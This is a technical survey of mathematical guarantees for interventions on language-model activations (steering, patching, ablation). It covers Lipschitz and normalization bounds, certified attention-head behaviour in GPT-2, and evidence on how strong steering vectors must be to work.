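Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector $v$, usually the difference between the average activations on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't. Patching overwrites $h$ with the activation $h'$ from another run of the model. Ablation removes something, for example the part of $h$ along a unit vector $u$. The three perturbations are

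$$\delta_{\text{steer}} = \alpha v, \qquad \delta_{\text{patch}} = h'-h, \qquad \delta_{\text{ablate}} = -(u^\top h)\,u.$$

The layers after the intervention form a function $F$ from the residual stream to the logits. A guarantee has to bound the difference between $F(h+\delta)$ and $F(h)$, where $h$ is the original activation and $\delta$ is the perturbation.

Running the model shows the effect of one known $\delta$ on one prompt, so no proof is needed. A proof is useful when it covers many cases at once, such as every strength $\alpha$ up to some limit, or one steering vector on every possible prompt. Certificates around single inputs can't provide the second kind of guarantee, since each covers only one prompt.

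### Slope times size

If the map $F$ from an activation to the logits has Lipschitz constant $K$, changing the activation by $\delta$ moves the logits by at most $K\|\delta\|$. *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) proves a version for changes at several layers of a simple feedforward network. Its bound multiplies the size of the change at each layer by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers and adds up the results. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to get a similar estimate. The estimate works for small changes, but it is a guarantee only if the terms left out of the expansion are also bounded.

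The bound is most useful after the last block, where only the final normalization and the linear map to the logits remain. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that adding $\delta$ to the input of layer normalization without learned scale changes the output by at most $\|\delta\|$ divided by the smaller of the input's standard deviations before and after the addition. In GPT-2 small, an activation vector whose entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. Adding a steering vector a tenth as long can lower the standard deviation to no less than 0.9, so the normalized vector changes by at most $2.77/0.9 = 3.08$. If the final map's weight vectors for two tokens differ by a vector of length 1, the difference between their logits changes by at most 3.08, so no steering vector of this length can reverse a lead of 4.

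The global bound is useless if even one block follows the intervention, because for weight matrices of norm 1, Emadi's theorem allows a GPT-2 block to amplify a change about 230 million times. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that an edit to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs together. Its method steers only the queries of attention heads. Adding $\lambda r$ to a query changes the score of token $j$ by $\lambda\,r^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ and leaves the keys and values alone. By the softmax bound, the amount of attention that shifts between tokens is then at most a quarter of the difference between the largest and smallest of these changes. This guarantee extends only as far as the head's output.

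*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also covers only one attention layer. It compares steering with adding a token to the prompt, and bounds the difference between the two outputs in terms of the distance between the current query and the query the steering vector was built for.

A range of strengths is easier to certify than a ball because, for a fixed prompt and direction, it is a line segment. If the margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of strength and strengths are tested at a spacing of $s$, the margin at any untested strength is within $Ks/2$ of the nearest measured margin. With $K=1{,}000$ and a spacing of 0.002, about 2,500 runs are enough to prove that the decision is the same for all strengths from 0 to 5, provided that every measured margin is above 1 and favours the same answer. With $K$ at 230 million, the same proof would take over 500 million runs.

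### The ceiling set by the final normalization

However large an intervention is, the final normalization rescales the result. The normalized entries add up to zero and their squares add up to at most $d$. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues use these two facts to limit each entry. If one entry is $z$, the other $d-1$ entries add up to $-z$, so their squares add up to at least $z^2/(d-1)$. Then

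$$z^2 + \frac{z^2}{d-1} \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |z| \le \sqrt{d-1}.$$

Coordinate $k$ of a layer normalization's output stays in an interval of width $2|\gamma_k|\sqrt{d-1}$ for every prompt and every intervention before the normalization, where $\gamma_k$ is the learned scale. For $d=768$ and a scale of 1, the width is about 55.

The ceiling is usually vacuous because a normalized coordinate typically has a size of about 1. With unit scale and no shift, it also can't certify a decision by itself. If the weight vectors of two tokens differ by $w$, one token's lead over the other can be anywhere from $-\sqrt d\,\|w\|$ to $\sqrt d\,\|w\|$ under the ceiling, so either token could win. A strong learned shift in favour of one token could in principle make the ceiling enough to certify the decision.

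The ceiling set by normalization is more useful inside a verifier, where it keeps the bounds from growing extremely wide. In a small two-layer transformer that Zhang and colleagues tested, the output bounds had an average width of 4,481 at the largest perturbation. Adding the normalization constraint reduced the width to 8.3.

Normalization also determines the effect of extremely strong steering. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that if $\alpha v$ is added at every position, then for any prompt the logits converge to $W\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$ as $\alpha$ grows, where $W$ is the final linear map. This happens because the sublayers read normalized inputs, so their outputs stay bounded and $\alpha v$ eventually outweighs everything else in the residual stream.

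The proposition gives the limit but not how quickly the normalized vector approaches it. If everything else in the final residual stream has length at most 100, and $\alpha v$ has length 10,000 and entries that sum to zero, then the normalized vector in GPT-2 small is within about 0.28 of its limit. At that length, the model hardly responds to the prompt. With a "joy" vector at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

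For moderate steering strengths $\alpha$, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their results in a simplified model, where the logits are linear in a freely chosen vector for each context and training has reproduced the data's probabilities exactly. For small $\alpha$, the prediction loss rises in proportion to $\alpha^2$, with no linear term, because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible loss. A real model isn't at that minimum, so a little steering in the right direction could improve it slightly. In their tests on eleven language models, the loss rose on both sides of zero and then levelled off at large strengths, as the limit predicts.

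### From logits to generated text

An intervention often stays active for a whole response, while a logit bound covers one token. Let $\delta$ now stand for a limit on how far the intervention moves the next-token distribution in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens), on every prefix that the two texts share. One can then sample both texts together so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they pick the same next token with probability at least $1-\delta$. After $T$ tokens they differ with probability at most

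$$1-(1-\delta)^T,$$

which is 99% for $\delta = 0.01$ and $T=500$.

Total variation alone can't give a better bound. If the original model always writes "A" and the altered one writes "B" 1% of the time, the two texts differ with exactly the probability that the bound allows. But a limit on how much the logits change rules out this example, because no finite change in the logits can raise a probability from zero to 1%.

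*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives a formula that makes use of this. It gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, when the logits change by a vector $\Delta$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 \tau\,\mathrm{Var}_\tau(\Delta)\,d\tau.$$

$\mathrm{Var}_\tau(\Delta)$ is the variance of $\Delta$'s entries when the token is drawn from the distribution after a share $\tau$ of the change. If the entries span a range of $r$, the variance is at most $r^2/4$, and the divergence is at most $r^2/8$. Divergences add up along a text, so $T$ tokens give at most $Tr^2/8$. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, then limits the difference between the two distributions over whole texts to

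$$\frac{r\sqrt T}{4}.$$

For $r = 0.04$, one token's distribution still moves by at most 0.01, but the bound for 500 tokens falls from 99% to 22%. Keeping that bound below 5% requires an $r$ of about 0.009, compared with 0.0004 under the cruder argument.

Both calculations need the logit bound to hold on every prefix the model might write, and there are far too many to certify one by one. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it always picks the token with the highest logit, so only one text matters. If the original text has 500 tokens, 500 certificates along it prove that the intervention changes none of them.

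### Certified patching

Interpretability researchers use patching to test whether a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for some behaviour. They replace the activations outside the circuit with zeros or averages and check whether the output stays about the same. This check covers only the replacement values they try.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify a circuit for a continuous set of replacements for the activations outside it. The set contains all combinations of these activations that some input in a given region can produce. For each reference input, the circuit's logits must stay within a tolerance of the full model's for every replacement in the set. To check this, they feed the outside activations from a full copy of the network into a copy of the circuit, and run the verifier α,β-CROWN on the combined network.

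Across four image tasks, 38–58% of the circuits found with zeros passed this test, as did 33–63% of those found with averages. The circuits found by searching with the certificate all passed and were about the same size as the others, but the search took 3 to 90 minutes instead of less than a second. This guarantee covers interventions, but only for small vision networks.

### Three questions about an attention head

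Zhang and colleagues ask what an attention head does throughout a perturbation set. They let every coordinate of every token shift by up to $\epsilon$ just after the embedding, which is where the residual stream begins. Their certificates answer three questions:

- Does the same token, or the same group of $k$ tokens, always get the most attention?
- Do certain chosen tokens always keep at least a given share of the attention?
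- Between what limits does the entropy of the attention, a measure of how spread out it is, stay?

The method uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie in the ranges 0.45–0.7, 0.2–0.5 and 0.15–0.4. The first token then always receives the most attention. Comparing the ranges separately doesn't prove this, because the second token's maximum of 0.5 exceeds the first token's minimum of 0.45. But the first and third tokens together receive at least 0.6 of the attention, so the second can receive at most 0.4.

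The ranges come from constrained polynomial zonotopes. Polynomial zonotopes, unlike ordinary ones, allow products of the factors that scale their generators, so they can represent a query-key product exactly. The constraints encode facts such as the sum of the weights. For example, let the query be $q = 1.5+0.5a$ and the two keys be $2+b$ and $1+b$, with $a$ and $b$ between $-1$ and $1$. The first score minus the second is exactly $q$, which is at least 1. Bounding the scores separately gives ranges of 1 to 6 and 0 to 4, which allow a difference as low as $-3$.

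For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate all earlier blocks together by their Jacobian at the original input. They keep the Jacobian's largest columns as generators and put everything else into a remainder. The alternative, propagating zonotopes block by block, certified nothing in the last layer of a four-layer test model.

### Two heads in GPT-2

Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2 small's first layer as duplicate-token heads, which respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences that repeat a name. At $\epsilon = 0.0005$, they certified that the most attended token stays the same in all 60 sentences for head 10, but in only one for head 1. They certified head 10 in 95% of the sentences at $\epsilon = 0.001$ and in none at $\epsilon = 0.002$.

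Inspecting single inputs reveals part of this difference, although they say it cannot. Without a perturbation, head 10 showed the expected pattern in all 60 sentences and head 1 in only 36. The certificates also suggest that most of head 1's correct patterns may not survive a tiny perturbation, unless the bounds are too loose. The bounds seem close in this layer, though, since over all heads the method certified 70.2% of cases and an attack left 72.7% unchanged.

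An attention head can be stable without being useful. Zhang and colleagues removed one of the two heads in a 1,218-parameter model and then attacked the pruned model. Keeping the head with less stable attention gave better results because that head followed the relevant token. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when they used certificates to choose which head to remove and 78.5% when they used gradients.

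### Results at 124 and 355 million parameters

The table gives the main results for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). "Survived" is the share of cases that an attack failed to change. For attention, a case is one head reading from one position.

| What has to stay the same | $\epsilon$ | Certified | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, most attended token in layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
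| Small, most attended token in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Small, most attended token in layer 3 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| Medium, most attended token in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| Medium, most attended token in layer 2 | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% |
| Small, predicted next token | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| Small, predicted next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| Small, predicted next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

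The figures for GPT-2 medium are for the second of its 24 layers and come from three short texts, each of which took about 45 minutes. GPT-2 medium has no result for its output, so the largest model with an end-to-end result has 124 million parameters.

For the next token, Zhang and colleagues compute the Jacobian of only the 20 highest logits. They bound the other 50,237 using a limit on how far the final hidden state can move. At $\epsilon = 0.002$, 90% of cases would pass if only the 20 highest logits counted, but the bound on the rest reduces this to 40%.

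Even a 98% pass rate per token is low for generated text. If each step of greedy decoding passed independently with that probability, a 500-token response would pass at every step about 0.004% of the time.

### A remainder estimated by sampling

Zhang and colleagues call all their certified results sound, but only some have a complete proof. In the first layer, the certificates for the most attended token use only formulas. Results for later layers and for the output need a bound on the error of the Jacobian approximation, which depends on how much the Jacobian changes within the perturbation set. They estimate this change by computing it at 30 sampled points, taking the largest value and adding a safety factor.

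Multiplying a sampled maximum by a fixed safety factor does not guarantee an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues use 20 samples and a factor of 2 to estimate how far the final hidden state can move. In GPT-2 small, for example, a text of eight tokens has 6,144 coordinates. If a quantity depended equally on all of them, the largest value from 20 random choices of signs would typically be only about 3% of the worst case, and doubling it would give about 6%.

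An earlier version with a factor of 1.5 gave two false certificates, where an attack changed the predicted token. After Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, attacks contradicted none of the output certificates for 150 texts at three radii each. These attacks follow gradients, so they find bad directions much better than random sampling does. This is good evidence that most of the certificates are true, but Zhang and colleagues chose the factor to remove failures in the same kind of test.

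They also argue that using the sampled estimate preserves soundness because an analytical bound on the error exists and the estimate never exceeds 1.33% of it. But an estimate below a valid upper bound can still be below the true error. A full proof would have to use the analytical bound, which is at least 75 times larger than the estimate. In the four-layer test model with eight numbers per token, the analytical error bound for the last layer is 125 at $\epsilon=0.005$. Normalization at unit scale already confines each coordinate there to an interval about 5.3 wide, so the analytical bound adds no information.

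Some of the published figures are also inconsistent with soundness. For the second question in GPT-2's first layer, the method certified 95.4% of cases at $\epsilon=0.001$, but only 89.0% survived the attack. A sound method cannot certify more cases than survive. Zhang and colleagues say the attack found perturbations that shift the attention in cases they had certified, which would make those certificates false. The certified entropy ranges are narrower than the ranges found under attack. Unless the certification and the attack used different perturbation sets, the proof or the code for these two questions contains an error.

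### How large steering vectors are

Useful steering is much stronger than the perturbations these methods can handle. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steers in steps of 5% of the average activation's length, up to 25% in either direction. Ataei's certificate for single heads in GPT-2 loses its second-order accuracy at about 0.4% of a token's length. The steering perturbations are roughly 12 to 60 times larger, though the two figures concern different models and layers.

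Smaller steering vectors may not work. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave Qwen and Llama models prompts with scrambled examples of a task and used steering to restore the correct behaviour. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference between activations on correct and scrambled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors of the natural length barely worked. Patching one layer with the activation from the correct prompt produced less than 2% of the effect of patching all remaining layers. Shih and colleagues tested one task per model and chose settings where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical.

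The gap is smaller in *MoRFI* (2026), where the best interventions on Llama 3.1 8B were 1.9 to 3.9 times as long as the shift from fine-tuning they were meant to undo.

Length is also a poor guide to a steering vector's effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) splits steering vectors according to how strongly the model's loss curves in each direction. The sharply curved part accounts for only 1–5% of a vector's squared length, but steering along it alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs in all 36 conditions tested. A bound based only on length must cover the worst direction, so it does not separate this part from the rest of the vector.

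### What steering experiments establish

No published certificate appears to cover steering a language model at practical strengths. *CANS* (October 2026) proves a theorem about steering by rescaling individual neurons. If $\Delta$ is the change in the scales, $g^\top\Delta$ is the estimated benefit and $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta \le \epsilon$ limits the change, then the largest estimated benefit is $\sqrt{2\epsilon\,g^\top F^{-1}g}$. The estimated benefit and the measure of change both approximate the network near its unsteered state, so the theorem gives the best intervention for the approximation but doesn't bound the behavior of the network itself.

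Tests on real tasks give the best evidence about which steering strengths are safe. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward or away from seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy. For each case, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect among those that seemed to lower scores on each of three ability tests by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then checked it on new questions. A choice passed if the effect persisted and the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for each ability score stayed within the limit. The share that passed was 37.5% with the 1-point limit, 72.7% with the 3-point limit and 76.8% with the 5-point limit.

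The strict 1-point limit may reject some harmless interventions. If steering corrects 2% of 1,500 answers and makes another 2% wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but the interval still extends about one point in each direction. A pass covers only questions like those in the tests, and Raj found that interventions that met the limits could still reduce abilities the three tests didn't measure.

Other studies also found a trade-off between steering strength and output quality. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 moved the logits on almost all prompts, but the text often became incoherent or off-topic. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that simple vector addition in Gemma 2 9B succeeded 30–40% of the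 time and reduced performance on other tasks by 10–20%.

Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as the average squared change along all feature directions other than the target. They prove that their method, in the limit of small optimization steps, finds the activation with the least damage for a required alignment with the target. On six benchmarks, higher damage correlated with lower accuracy, with coefficients below $-0.9$. But a low average can include a large change to one feature. Moving one feature in a hundred by 1 gives the same damage as moving all of them by 0.1, even if that one feature makes the model refuse dangerous requests.
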